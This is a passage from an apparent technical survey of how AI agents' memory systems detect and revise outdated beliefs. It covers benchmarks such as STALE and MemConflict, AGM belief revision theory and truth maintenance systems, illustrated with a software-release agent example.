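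| LightMem | Spring | 52.5 | 1.0 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | Spring | 91.0 | 78.0 | 32.0 | 89.0 | 75.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, retrieval | August | 61.5 | 21.5 | 63.5 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, retrieval and audit | August | 80.0 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 73.6 |

On direct conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the outdated beliefs when asked about them, but resisted only 30% of the questions that assumed they were still true. This gap matters because people's requests often contain assumptions. A colleague is more likely to tell the release agent to sign the new build with K than to ask whether K is still valid.

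The rows do not rank the models fairly, because Gemini read the whole history while Sonnet 5 read only short excerpts. Those excerpts contained both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios. A different model also graded Sun and He's rows, though *STALE*'s own grader gave nearly the same totals, 37.5% before the final audit and 73.8% after it. Models released since August may do better.

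Language models wrote the scenarios, and people checked and edited them. Each scenario contains a single change. Some of the inferences are also weak. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot. This is meant to show that the user has moved, but the user could just as easily be on holiday. The grading instructions for the recognition question partly allow for this by accepting answers that treat the old belief as possibly out of date. On a sample of 240 responses, the grader agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time.

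### Where LightMem loses the update

*STALE* traced what LightMem stored and retrieved to find out why memory systems fail. The new evidence was among the 20 retrieved memories for 77.5% of the recognition and presupposing questions. When it was, LightMem still got 56.1% of the recognition questions and 99.0% of the presupposing questions wrong. In one scenario, it correctly reported that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. But when a question assumed that she still lived in Seattle, the old entry came first in the search results and the best Austin entry came tenth, and LightMem began its answer with advice about Seattle.

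The failure began earlier, when LightMem stored the new evidence. It retrieved three existing entries for comparison, and these included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It flagged only 3.3% of those outdated entries for updating, so it corrected the right entry in about 2% of all cases (60.5% × 3.3%). Perfect retrieval would have raised that to only 3.3% if the flagging rate had stayed the same, so the main weakness was in deciding how the new evidence affected the old entry.

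### Deciding at write time

CUPMem makes that decision a separate step for every incoming conversation. Its store has ten domains, such as health and mobility, or routine and transport, each divided into slots for particular attributes. A language model picks out remarks that bear on the user's current state and assigns each to a slot, so the broken leg goes under health. CUPMem compares the new value with the slot's existing contents. It then looks for older entries elsewhere that the change might affect, by prompting the model to list other parts of the user's life that a change in health could alter and by running a limited search of the remaining entries.

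For each older entry that this search finds, the model chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Keep** leaves the entry active. The broken leg gives no reason to doubt where the user works.
- **Stale** moves the entry to the archive with its evidence. If the user was training for a race next week, that plan is over, and nothing has to take its place.
- **Replace** archives the old value and makes the new one current, as when Austin replaces Seattle.
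- **Unknown** applies when the old value is no longer safe to use but the evidence does not settle on a new one. The user probably cannot cycle, but she has not said how she now gets to work. CUPMem marks her current commute as unknown, which stops the bicycle from serving as the default.

CUPMem allows only later evidence to change an earlier entry. When it receives a question, it checks whether the question's assumptions are supported, outdated or unresolved, and answers using only active entries.

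With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was greatest on questions that presupposed the old belief. CUPMem was much weaker at applying the new state unprompted, scoring 32% on direct conflicts. The model's age may explain part of this weakness. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) ran CUPMem with a Qwen model on 60 propagated conflicts, recast as cases in which an agent returns to a team after an absence. CUPMem scored 80.6% overall and 75% on unprompted application, but used about two million tokens per case, roughly nine times as many as the simpler methods. It is also limited by its slots, which describe a person's life and have no place for a signing key, so a builder would have to write a new set for the release agent.

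*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler write-time rule for claims that a program can label with a key, such as "publishing day". It counts the observations that support an entry, s, and those that conflict with it, f, and estimates the chance that the entry is valid as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It revokes the entry if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. An entry with six confirmations would need 16 contradictions to be revoked this way, so a second rule uses only recent outcomes and can act on as few as three. TEPA archives revoked entries.

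Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which the tool that worked for a kind of file changed without notice. After the change, an agent that kept every memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, an agent with no memory 30.9%, and TEPA 95.0%. Last-write-wins, the rule that the newest entry for a key replaces the older one, also scored 21.0%. In this test it recorded only successful attempts, so the old entry stayed until another tool worked. TEPA can revoke an entry before it has a replacement, much as CUPMem can mark a value as unknown.

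Marking a claim as outdated at write time helps only if the search uses the mark. Graphiti, the graph-based store with dates, marks superseded entries, but Murshed found that its default search does not use the marks.

### Deciding at read time

A system can also leave stored claims unchanged and check whether they are outdated only when a question arrives. This saves work on claims that nobody asks about again, and the system can use the question to tell which changes matter. Sun and He's system lets the model draft an answer and then audits the draft. Checking each statement in the draft can miss outdated beliefs, because a plan can depend on a belief without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may consist of places in Seattle and never mention that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts statement by statement, it caught every outdated premise in answers to the presupposing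 questions but only 38% in answers to open requests. The system therefore also lists what has changed in the user's life and checks the draft against each change.

The audit nearly doubled Sonnet 5's score, for about $0.34 per scenario. It also rewrote 80% of answers that involved no conflict, mostly by adding needless confirmation questions. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3%. The release agent could use the full version before publishing and the repair-only version for routine questions.

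Xiong and colleagues built a system that checks an agent's saved notes when the agent rejoins a team. It compares the notes with everything that happened during the absence, first applying explicit replacements and then looking for events that undermine a note indirectly. In September 2026, it raised accuracy on *STALE*'s propagated conflicts from 28.3% to 52.3% with a Qwen model and from 70.3% to 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with giving the agent its notes unchecked. It brought no consistent gain on another benchmark, where updates stated outright what they replaced, so most of the extra work helps only when changes are implicit.

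### Scheduled review

The decision can also wait for a periodic review of the whole store. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced such a process, called "dreaming", in May 2026. It goes through past sessions and memory stores on a schedule, looks for patterns and reorganises the memories. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or approve the changes first.

The main advantage of such a review is that it covers multiple sessions and agents. A review of both sessions could have caught the loss of access rights that Kwon's agents never saw. The disadvantage is delay. If the review runs at midnight and the security staff revoke K at nine in the morning, the release agent can go on relying on K for fifteen hours. Anthropic reports that task completion rose about sixfold when the legal software company Harvey tested dreaming, but this does not show how well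 the process finds outdated claims. A review suits slow-changing matters such as F, while K still needs a check before each release.

### When the newest claim should win

When a new statement openly contradicts an old one, keeping the newer one (last-write-wins) works fairly well. The conflict tasks of MemoryAgentBench, a widely used test of agent memory, use numbered lists of statements in which later ones contradict earlier ones. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (October 2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp implemented this rule as a fixed program without a language model. The program answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly, including 94.0% of those that need one fact and 66.5% of those that need several. On the three lists they had not used to develop it, it scored 74.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scored 75.0% overall.

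Of the program's 158 errors, 67 were on questions whose official answer cannot be reached from the latest statements. One list gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, yet the official answer to a question that depends on the capital is New Delhi. A high score on these tasks mainly shows that an agent keeps track of the order of statements. TEPA and plain last-write-wins both scored 89.0% on the shortest list of single-fact questions, so TEPA's extra machinery did not improve the score there.

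MemoryAgentBench's instructions guarantee that the newest statement is right, but an agent doing real work cannot assume this. Preferring the newest statement is sound when a fact has only one value at a time, both statements cover the same cases, their order reflects when each was true, and the later source is reliable enough. If the team adds a second signing key, K is still valid. If security fixes go out on any day, F still holds for ordinary releases. And if the agent imports an old chat log in June, a message from January will be the newest entry in the store even though it describes an earlier arrangement.

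*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around these distinctions. In its dynamic conflicts, a later true statement should replace the earlier one. In its static conflicts, a later false statement should not, and in its conditional conflicts, both statements hold under different conditions. *EMIR²* (2026) reports that none of six memory systems answered more than 50% of the dynamic questions or 44% of the static ones correctly. Skill at replacing old values evidently does not carry over to recognizing when to keep them. LangMem scored highest of the six on dynamic conflicts, at 49.7%, but only 15.6% on conditional ones, where four of the others scored above 70%.

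When the agent cannot tell which kind of conflict it faces, it should keep both claims and show that they conflict. *StateFuse* (2026) compared ways of presenting conflicting memories to agents that could verify a claim before acting. Agents that saw the conflict and could hold off acting succeeded every time after verification. When the store had reduced the conflict to a single value, agents succeeded in 60% of cases and acted with false confidence in the other 40%. *MoM* (2026) points out that keeping the older entry also makes it possible to undo a mistaken replacement. A report of a stolen laptop is enough reason for the release agent to mark K's status as unknown and ask the security staff before it signs anything else.

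## Choosing which beliefs to give up: belief revision theory

When an agent is told that publishing has moved to Thursdays, it can see that the Friday entry must be removed. The choice is harder when new evidence contradicts several stored claims together but none of them alone. Suppose the release agent holds K (the signing key is valid), S (library L is signed with K) and a rule R, "if K and S, then V", where V is the claim that L may be published. It has no audit to rely on. The head of security then tells it that V is false. Any two of K, S and R are consistent with this, but all three together imply V, so the agent must give up at least one.

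Belief revision theory is the branch of logic that studies such choices. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out its standard form, known as AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been studying conditional sentences.

### Belief sets and three kinds of change

AGM represents what an agent believes as a belief set, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. In symbols, a belief set B satisfies B = Cn(B), where Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X. (Textbooks usually call the belief set K, but here K already stands for the signing key.) The release agent's belief set contains V, which follows from K, S and R. It also contains "V or the moon is made of cheese" and infinitely many other sentences that nobody would store. No real agent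 draws all these conclusions, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took a belief set to contain what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has worked out those commitments.

In the notation below, ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", and p ∨ q means "p or q". AGM has three operations:

- **Expansion**, B + p = Cn(B ∪ {p}), adds p without checking for conflicts. If p contradicts B, the result contains every sentence whatsoever, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.
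- **Contraction**, B ÷ p, gives up p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. Retracting V is a contraction.
- **Revision**, B ∗ p, adds p and gives up whatever is needed to keep the beliefs consistent.

Expansion has an exact definition, but contraction and revision leave a choice open. AGM constrains the choice with postulates, conditions that any rational operation should meet. These are the basic ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives them:

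| Postulate | Contraction | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result is a belief set: B ÷ p = Cn(B ÷ p) | The result is a belief set: B ∗ p = Cn(B ∗ p) |
| Success | p is gone, unless it is a logical truth: p ∉ B ÷ p | p is present: p ∈ B ∗ p |
| Inclusion | Nothing new comes in: B ÷ p ⊆ B | Nothing comes in beyond what p adds to B: B ∗ p ⊆ B + p |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ B, nothing changes: B ÷ p = B | If ¬p ∉ B, the agent simply adds p: B ∗ p = B + p |
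| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, B ÷ p = B ÷ q | If p and q are logically equivalent, B ∗ p = B ∗ q |
| Recovery | Putting p back restores everything: B ⊆ (B ÷ p) + p | |
| Consistency | | B ∗ p is consistent if p is |

Supplementary postulates cover compound sentences. For revision, they require that learning p ∧ q has the same result as learning p and then adding q, provided that q does not contradict what the agent believes after learning p.

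Two equations connect contraction and revision. The Levi identity, B ∗ p = (B ÷ ¬p) + p, defines revision in terms of contraction. To accept p, an agent first stops believing that p is false, then adds p. The Harper identity, B ÷ p = B ∩ (B ∗ ¬p), defines contraction in terms of revision. An agent that retracts p keeps only the beliefs it would still hold if it learned that p was false.

### Three ways to make room for the news

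By the Levi identity, the release agent should accept ¬V by first retracting V. A remainder is a largest possible subset of its beliefs that does not imply V. For the three sentences K, S and R, there are three remainders, and each fits a different story about what went wrong:

- {S, R} drops K. Once the agent adds ¬V, it can infer that the key is invalid.
- {K, R} drops S. The agent can then infer that L does not carry a signature made with this key.
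- {K, S} drops the rule. The key and the signature are fine, but something else, such as a licence dispute, stands in the way of publishing.

AGM's partial meet contraction uses a selection function to pick the best remainders and keeps only what they have in common. If {S, R} alone is best, the agent gives up only K. If {S, R} and {K, R} are equally good, it keeps R and gives up both K and S. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that an operation on belief sets satisfies the six contraction postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction for some selection function. The postulates therefore allow all three stories, and the agent needs another reason to prefer one.

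They also allow some very bad choices. If the selection function always picks every remainder of the full belief set, then after learning ¬V the agent believes only ¬V and its consequences. It has forgotten F, the claim that the team publishes on Fridays, which is unrelated to the ban. If the function always picks exactly one remainder, the agent ends up believing too much. Take any sentence q on which the agent has no opinion. Its belief set contains both "V or q" and "V or ¬q", because both follow from V. A remainder cannot contain both, since together they imply V, but it must contain one of them because it is as large as possible. When the agent adds ¬V, it therefore comes to believe either q or ¬q, so news about one library would give it an opinion on everything, including next month's weather.

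### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should choose which beliefs to give up by their epistemic entrenchment, meaning how unwilling it is to give each one up. The entrenchment ordering has to be transitive and meet four other conditions. A sentence is never more entrenched than its consequences, because giving up a consequence means giving up the sentence too. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Sentences the agent does not believe are at the bottom of the ordering, and only logical truths are at the top. An agent that retracts p keeps another belief q exactly when p is less entrenched than p ∨ q.

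The disjunction in this rule tests whether q would survive if p turned out to be false. Suppose K is the release agent's least entrenched belief, because twelve days have passed since the last check. S is more entrenched, and R more entrenched still. The conditions imply that V is at least as entrenched as K, its weakest premise. Suppose the two are equally entrenched. If V turned out to be false, the agent would doubt K first, so "V or K" is no more entrenched than V, and the agent gives up K. "V or S" is as entrenched as S, so the agent keeps S. "V or R" is logically equivalent to R, so the agent keeps R too.

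The agent now believes S, R and ¬V, which together imply that the key is invalid. That conclusion may well be wrong. If a licence dispute caused the ban, the key is fine and R was too simple. Gärdenfors's advice would not have helped. He suggested ranking beliefs by their explanatory power and informational value, so that laws of nature generally outrank single facts, and by analogy a general rule such as R would outrank K and S. That is reasonable in physics, but a release team's rules of thumb have exceptions. Usefulness is also a poor sign of truth, since the release agent uses K every time it publishes, however long ago it checked the key.

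Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain such an ordering from users, data or expert knowledge. The agent could rank beliefs by the time since they were last checked or by the reliability of their source. The ordering must also compare every pair of beliefs, so the agent has to decide whether F is more entrenched than S, even though the answer is not obvious.

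### The trouble with recovery

Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. Under it, an agent that retracts p and later accepts p again must get back everything it lost. This seems right for someone who believes she has a dollar in her pocket, comes to doubt it and then finds the dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which it seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells him that she had a child. Recovery then requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, as the novel said.

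This happens because of the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". The reader's belief set contained it only because it follows from "she had a son". Recovery requires him to keep it when he stops believing that she had a child, so as soon as he believes again that she had a child, he also believes again that she had a son.

The release agent could be misled in the same way about A, the claim that an outside audit cleared L. Suppose the auditor's report turns out to be forged, and the agent stops believing that any auditor examined L. A colleague then mentions that an auditor did examine it. Under recovery, the agent again believes that the audit cleared L, although the auditor may have found serious faults.

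*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* argues against the supposed counterexamples but agrees that some of their insight is worth keeping. A defender of recovery can say that an agent that discovers a forgery should give up everything it took from the report, including the leftover conditional, and so is retracting more than one sentence. I see no logical flaw in this reply, but a belief set does not record which sentences came from the report.

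Replacing recovery has proved difficult. One postulate that looks weaker requires only that each sentence the agent gives up must have played some part in implying p, but for belief sets it implies recovery. Another approach, severe withdrawal, keeps only beliefs more entrenched than p. It avoids recovery, but it discards beliefs that have nothing to do with p. An agent that used severe withdrawal to retract S would also lose F if F were no more entrenched than S.

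### Belief bases

These problems are easier to avoid if the theory distinguishes the beliefs an agent holds in their own right from those that only follow from other beliefs. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others developed this approach using belief bases, which are sets of sentences that need not contain everything that follows from them. The agent changes the base, then works out again what follows from it.

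Two bases can imply the same beliefs and still change differently. For example, {K, S, R} and {K, S, R, V} both imply K, S, R and V. If the agent retracts K, the smaller base becomes {S, R}, and V no longer follows. The larger base becomes {S, R, V}, so the agent still believes that L may be published. Many agent memories resemble the larger base because they save each conclusion as a separate entry. An agent that stores V separately needs a record that V depends on K and S. Truth maintenance systems provide such records.

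Recovery no longer holds for belief bases. If A is in the base and "an auditor examined L" merely follows from it, retracting that claim removes A. Adding the claim back does not restore A. A postulate called relevance replaces recovery. It prevents needless losses by allowing the agent to remove a sentence only if that sentence helps to imply the one the agent is retracting.

Bases also show how much an agent has to give up. A kernel for V is a set of sentences that implies V but would not if any sentence were removed. If the agent does have the audit, its base contains A and a second rule, "if A, then V", as well as K, S and R. V then has two kernels, one containing K, S and R and the other containing A and the second rule. To retract V, the agent must remove at least one sentence from each. Finding that the key is invalid would not explain the ban on publishing L, because the audit would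 still have cleared L.

A base can also remain useful when it is inconsistent. The set {"the team publishes on Fridays only", "the team publishes on Thursdays only"} is contradictory, but the agent can still see the two entries and try to work out which is right. The corresponding belief set contains every sentence, so nothing in it shows where the contradiction arose.

### Correcting a mistake and following a change

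AGM treats new information as a discovery about a world that stays the same. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued that the theory needs a separate operation, called update, for when the world has changed. They wrote that the AGM postulates "must be drastically modified" to describe update.

Suppose the release agent knows that the security staff have revoked exactly one of two old keys, but not which one. If a colleague checks the log and reports that it was key 1, the agent can conclude that key 2 is still valid. Suppose instead that the staff run a script that revokes key 1 if it is still valid. Key 1 is now certainly revoked, but the agent doesn't know whether key 2 is still valid, because the earlier revocation could have been of either key.

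The old beliefs and the new sentence, "key 1 is revoked", are the same in both cases, but the agent should use revision for the report from the log and update for the script. If it used revision for the script, it would conclude that key 2 is valid and might publish with a revoked key. This error comes from the vacuity postulate, which requires the agent to keep all its old beliefs when the new sentence doesn't contradict them. The agent would therefore add the new sentence and still believe that only one key has been revoked.

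Update instead takes each situation the agent thought possible and changes it as little as necessary to make the new sentence true. The agent then believes whatever holds in all the resulting situations. If key 1 was already revoked, nothing changes, but if key 2 was the revoked one, both keys are revoked after the script runs. Revision compares situations with the agent's beliefs as a whole, so it can rule some situations out.

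*A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on several strong assumptions that may restrict its use in AI. Under their definition, every past the agent thought possible remains possible, so the agent never learns from an update alone that it was mistaken before.

An agent can avoid choosing between the two operations if it records the time to which each claim refers. It then stores the colleague's report as a claim that key 1 was revoked as of Monday, the time of the original belief, and the script's result as a claim that key 1 is revoked as of Tuesday. Only the Monday claim shows which key the staff had revoked.

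### Repeated revision

A working agent revises its beliefs many times, but the basic postulates cover only a single revision. They do not determine the new entrenchment ordering or how firmly the agent holds what it has just learned. In *Ranks AGM Style*, Spohn calls this a central failure and says the theory "does not deserve its name" until it solves the problem.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, added four postulates. They concern an agent that learns p and then q:

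1. If q implies p, then (B ∗ p) ∗ q = B ∗ q. Learning the more specific q makes the earlier news redundant.
2. If q implies ¬p, then (B ∗ p) ∗ q = B ∗ q. Later news that contradicts p cancels its effect.
3. If p ∈ B ∗ q, then p ∈ (B ∗ p) ∗ q. If the agent would believe p after learning q alone, it still believes p when it learns p first.
4. If ¬p ∉ B ∗ q, then ¬p ∉ (B ∗ p) ∗ q. Learning p first cannot cause the agent to reject p after it learns q.

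These postulates leave important cases open. Boutilier's natural revision changes the ordering as little as accepting the news requires. It moves the most plausible situations in which the news is true to the front and leaves the rest in place. Suppose the release agent accepts the ban this way and gives up K, then asks the key server, which confirms that the key is valid. The most plausible situation with a valid key is still the one the agent originally believed in, where K, S and V are all true, so the agent again believes that L may be published, though nobody has lifted the ban. None of the four postulates rules this out, because K implies neither V nor ¬V, and the agent's original beliefs included both K and V.

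*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) describes the other extreme, radical revision, which accepts new information with maximal entrenchment, so nothing can dislodge it later. Under this rule, the head of security could never lift the ban.

Spohn's ranking functions let the agent set how firmly it accepts each new piece of information. They give every possible situation a rank, with 0 for situations the agent does not disbelieve and higher ranks for less plausible ones. The agent believes p if p is true in every situation of rank 0, and the strength of that belief is the lowest rank of any situation in which p is false. To accept p with firmness n, the agent shifts the ranks of all situations in which p is true by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. It then shifts the ranks of all situations in which p is false by a single amount, so that the lowest becomes n. This keeps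 the order within each group the same.

For the release agent, let an invalid key add 1 to a situation's rank, a wrong signature claim add 2, and a broken rule add 3. This reproduces the earlier ordering, with K weakest and R strongest. The agent learns of the ban, then checks the key, then checks the signature again, and accepts each result with firmness 3:

| Situation | At the start | After the ban | After the key check | After the signature check |
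|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K, S, V | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| K, S, not V | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| K, not S, V | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| K, not S, not V | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| not K, S, V | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| not K, S, not V | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| not K, not S, V | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| not K, not S, not V | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

After the ban, the agent thinks the key is invalid. When the key server confirms the key, the agent suspects the signature instead. When the signature also passes, the only situation of rank 0 is the one where K and S are true and V is false, so the agent gives up the rule. It has reached the licence dispute, or a similar explanation, by elimination.

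The result depends on how firmly the agent accepted the ban. With firmness 1 instead of 3, the same two checks would lead it to believe V again and reject the ban. With firmness 2, it would have no opinion on V. The method handles repeated changes well, but the agent needs a source for the numbers, and small differences between them can decide whether it publishes.

Researchers have yet to agree on how to handle repeated revision. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, wrote that AGM still had no fully satisfactory solution. They also proved that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates conflict with an axiom by Rohit Parikh, which protects beliefs unrelated to the new information. Such protection would stop a ban on L from making the agent forget about Fridays.

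### News that the agent need not accept

So far the agent has had to accept whatever it was told, as the success postulate requires. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) states the assumption behind this postulate, which is that the new information is correct beyond doubt, while the old beliefs may be wrong. Almeida and Casals point out the oddity that new information overrides even deeply entrenched beliefs when it arrives, but loses its special status as soon as the agent has accepted it. The success postulate is dangerous for an agent that reads web pages and messages from strangers, because a line in a downloaded file could replace K just by arriving last.

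Several theories drop the postulate. Credibility-limited revision starts with a set C of credible sentences. If the news p is in C, the agent revises by p as usual. Otherwise it changes nothing. Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects any news that contradicts them. The release agent's core might include "only the security staff can replace a signing key". The agent would then reject a message saying that a contractor had replaced K.

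In other versions, the agent weighs new information against the beliefs it contradicts. In semi-revision, the agent adds the new information to its belief base, even if this creates a contradiction, and then restores consistency by removing either the new information or some of the older entries. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of a message. If a developer writes that the build has failed and the key must therefore be invalid, the agent can store the failed build and leave out the developer's guess about the key.

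These theories describe what an agent does once it knows what is credible, but not how it finds out. The credible set C must be supplied from outside, just like the entrenchment ordering. Defining C as a set of sentences is also awkward, because an agent often has to judge the sender as well. "K is invalid" deserves belief when it comes from the security staff, but much less when it comes from a comment in someone else's code.

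### Using the theory in a real agent

The postulates are useful as tests for memory software. Vacuity for revision requires that adding a claim compatible with everything in the store removes nothing. The rule in *TASK Memory* that replaced any older entry about the same subject fails this test. Extensionality requires that rewording a message doesn't change its effect, which a tester can check by sending the same news in several wordings. Researchers have similarly used the theory to judge edits to the facts in a model's weights.

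An agent can satisfy every postulate and still hold false beliefs, for example by blaming the key for a licence dispute. AGM also treats a claim as either believed or not, whereas the expiry rule used probabilities, and the two are hard to combine. Suppose the agent believes any claim with a probability above 95%. If K and S are independent and each has a probability of 96%, the agent believes both, but the probability that both are true is about 92%. The agent therefore doesn't believe "K and S", although AGM requires a belief set that contains K and S separately to contain "K and S" too.

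AGM revision is also hard to compute. Almeida and Casals describe it as co-NP-complete in the worst case, which means no known method stays fast for every problem as the number of claims grows. The table above needed eight rows for three claims, and a table for thirty claims would need more than a billion. Working with a small belief base helps, since most stored claims have no bearing on a given piece of news.

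An agent built on a language model probably has more trouble with an earlier step, identifying which stored beliefs new information affects. AGM assumes that the logical relations between sentences are already known. If the model doesn't connect the report of a stolen laptop to K, revision by the report leaves K untouched, and this doesn't violate the theory. Most of LightMem's failures in the *STALE* tests were of this kind.

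An agent's beliefs are also stored in several places. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's own weights, and describes applying AGM across them as an open challenge. The release agent could remove K from its store in a way that satisfies every postulate and still read in last week's summary that the key is valid.

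## Recording reasons: truth maintenance systems

If an agent stores V, the claim that library L may be published, as a separate entry, it needs a record of what V depends on. Without one, it will keep V after the contraction of K. A truth maintenance system is a program that records the justifications for each conclusion and uses them to work out which conclusions still have support. McAllester (1990) recounts in *Truth Maintenance* that Jon Doyle described one in his master's thesis at MIT in 1978. Doyle published it in 1979. It was a separate module that any reasoning program could use to keep track of what its conclusions depended on.

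### Doyle's labels

Doyle's system represents each claim with a node and labels the node IN if the agent believes the claim and OUT if it does not. As with retraction, an OUT label doesn't mean the claim is false, and the opposite claim would need its own node.

A justification has an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every claim in its in-list is IN and every claim in its out-list is OUT, and one valid justification is enough to make a claim IN. A justification with both lists empty makes its claim a premise, which is always IN. The release agent might record these justifications:

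| Claim | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| K | The status page listed the key as valid | The security staff revoked the key; the status page was out of date |
| S | The signature check passed | |
| A | The auditor's report cleared L | The auditors withdrew the report |
| V | K, S | |
| V | A | |

K's out-list can hold both of Pollock's kinds of defeater, the revocation notice and the news that the status page is outdated. Either one makes K go OUT.

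If the revocation notice arrives, the program labels K OUT and follows the recorded links to every claim whose current support includes K. It suspends those claims' labels and looks for another valid justification for each. V has lost its support from K and S, but A is still IN, so the program labels V IN again and records A as its support. If the auditors then withdraw their report, both A and V go OUT. S stays IN throughout because the file still carries the signature.

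The program deletes nothing during all this. If the security staff explain that they sent the notice by mistake, K comes back IN and so does V, without the agent having to repeat the reasoning.

### Circular support

Suppose the agent adds L to a list of approved libraries because it has concluded V. A month later it reads the list and records "L is on the approved list" as another justification for V. Each claim now supports the other. When K and A both go OUT, the agent could keep both V and the list entry IN, because each would still have a valid justification. A program that checked only for one valid justification per claim would never withdraw either.

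Doyle's system therefore requires every IN claim to have a non-circular argument, one that can be built step by step without using the claim itself. To enforce this, the relabelling procedure suspends V and the list entry together. Neither has a justification whose in-list is already IN, so the procedure labels both OUT. Agents can easily create such loops, for example by writing a summary of their beliefs and later citing the summary as evidence for them.

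Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, points out that a set of justifications with out-lists may also allow several labellings, or none. If the agent believes "use server 1" unless it believes "use server 2", and the other way round, either claim can be IN with the other OUT. If a claim's only justification is that the claim itself is OUT, no labelling works, because the claim must come IN whenever it is OUT. When several labellings are possible, the system tries to change as few labels as it can, but only approximates the smallest change because finding it takes too long.

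### Tracing a contradiction to an assumption

The module doesn't process the meaning of nodes, so it cannot detect that two claims conflict. The reasoning program has to declare the contradiction. The module then uses dependency-directed backtracking, which traces the contradiction's recorded support back to assumptions. An assumption here is a claim whose current justification has at least one item in its out-list, so the agent holds it only because it lacks contrary evidence. The backtracker picks one of these assumptions and makes it go OUT by adding a justification for an item in that out-list.

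In the earlier case, the head of security says that L may not be published. The agent stores the ban as a premise and declares that V and the ban contradict each other. If V currently rests on K and S, the only assumption behind it is K. The backtracker adds a justification for "the security staff revoked the key", and K goes OUT. V is still IN through A, so the contradiction remains, and the backtracker does the same to A. V then goes OUT, but the agent now believes that the staff revoked the key and that the auditors withdrew their report. If the real cause was a licence dispute, both beliefs are false.

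The problem is in the table of justifications, which allows no other explanation. A builder can add "someone has put L on hold" to the out-list of both justifications for V. When the ban arrives, V then goes OUT by ordinary relabelling, and K, S and A stay IN. Any justification that licenses an action probably needs a similar entry, since nobody can list in advance everything that might block the action.

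Doyle and others developed these methods to make searches faster. When a search fails, ordinary backtracking returns to the most recent choice, even if that choice didn't cause the failure. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, gives an example with three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, where testing a combination means computing very large factorials. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 of these computations, and ordinary backtracking takes 14. A program that records what each result depends on can reuse results, and needs 6. It also records each set of assumptions that led to a contradiction, so that it never tries them together again. Such a set is called a nogood.

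### De Kleer's labels

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. To find out whether V would still hold without A, the agent has to withdraw A, relabel the store and put A back. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system works out in advance which beliefs hold under each combination of assumptions.

In this system an assumption is a claim that the agent may choose to rely on, and an environment is a set of assumptions. An environment is consistent if it contains no nogood. A claim's label is now a list of the smallest consistent environments from which the claim follows, instead of IN or OUT. Suppose the agent treats K, S and A as assumptions, so their labels are {K}, {S} and {A}. To compute V's label, the program goes through V's justifications and, for each one, combines an environment from the label of every supporting claim. The justification from K and S gives {K} ∪ {S} = {K,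 S}, and the one from A gives {A}. The program then removes any environment that contains a nogood or a smaller environment already in the label. V's label is therefore {K, S} and {A}. The set {K, S, A} also supports V, but the label omits it because it contains {A}.

To check whether V holds under a given set of assumptions, the program only has to see whether the set contains one of the environments in V's label. V holds under {S, A}, for example, but not under {S} alone. When the agent rules K out, the program records {K} as a nogood and removes every environment that contains K from every label in the store:

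| Event | V in Doyle's system | V's label in de Kleer's system | Nogoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, S and A all hold | IN, through K and S | {K, S}, {A} | None |
| The agent rules out K | IN, through A | {A} | {K} |
| The agent also rules out A | OUT | Empty | {K}, {A} |

Circular support does no harm here. The entry in the approved list inherits V's label, and passing that label back to V adds nothing to it. When V's label becomes empty, the entry's label becomes empty too.

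De Kleer's system also doesn't have to choose which assumption to reject because of the ban. If the agent treats the ban as a further assumption B, the contradiction between V and B produces two nogoods, {K, S, B} and {A, B}. The claims in each nogood cannot all be true, but K, S, A and B each remain available. This suits an agent that is still investigating. If it has to decide today whether to publish, it still needs something like an entrenchment ordering to choose between them.

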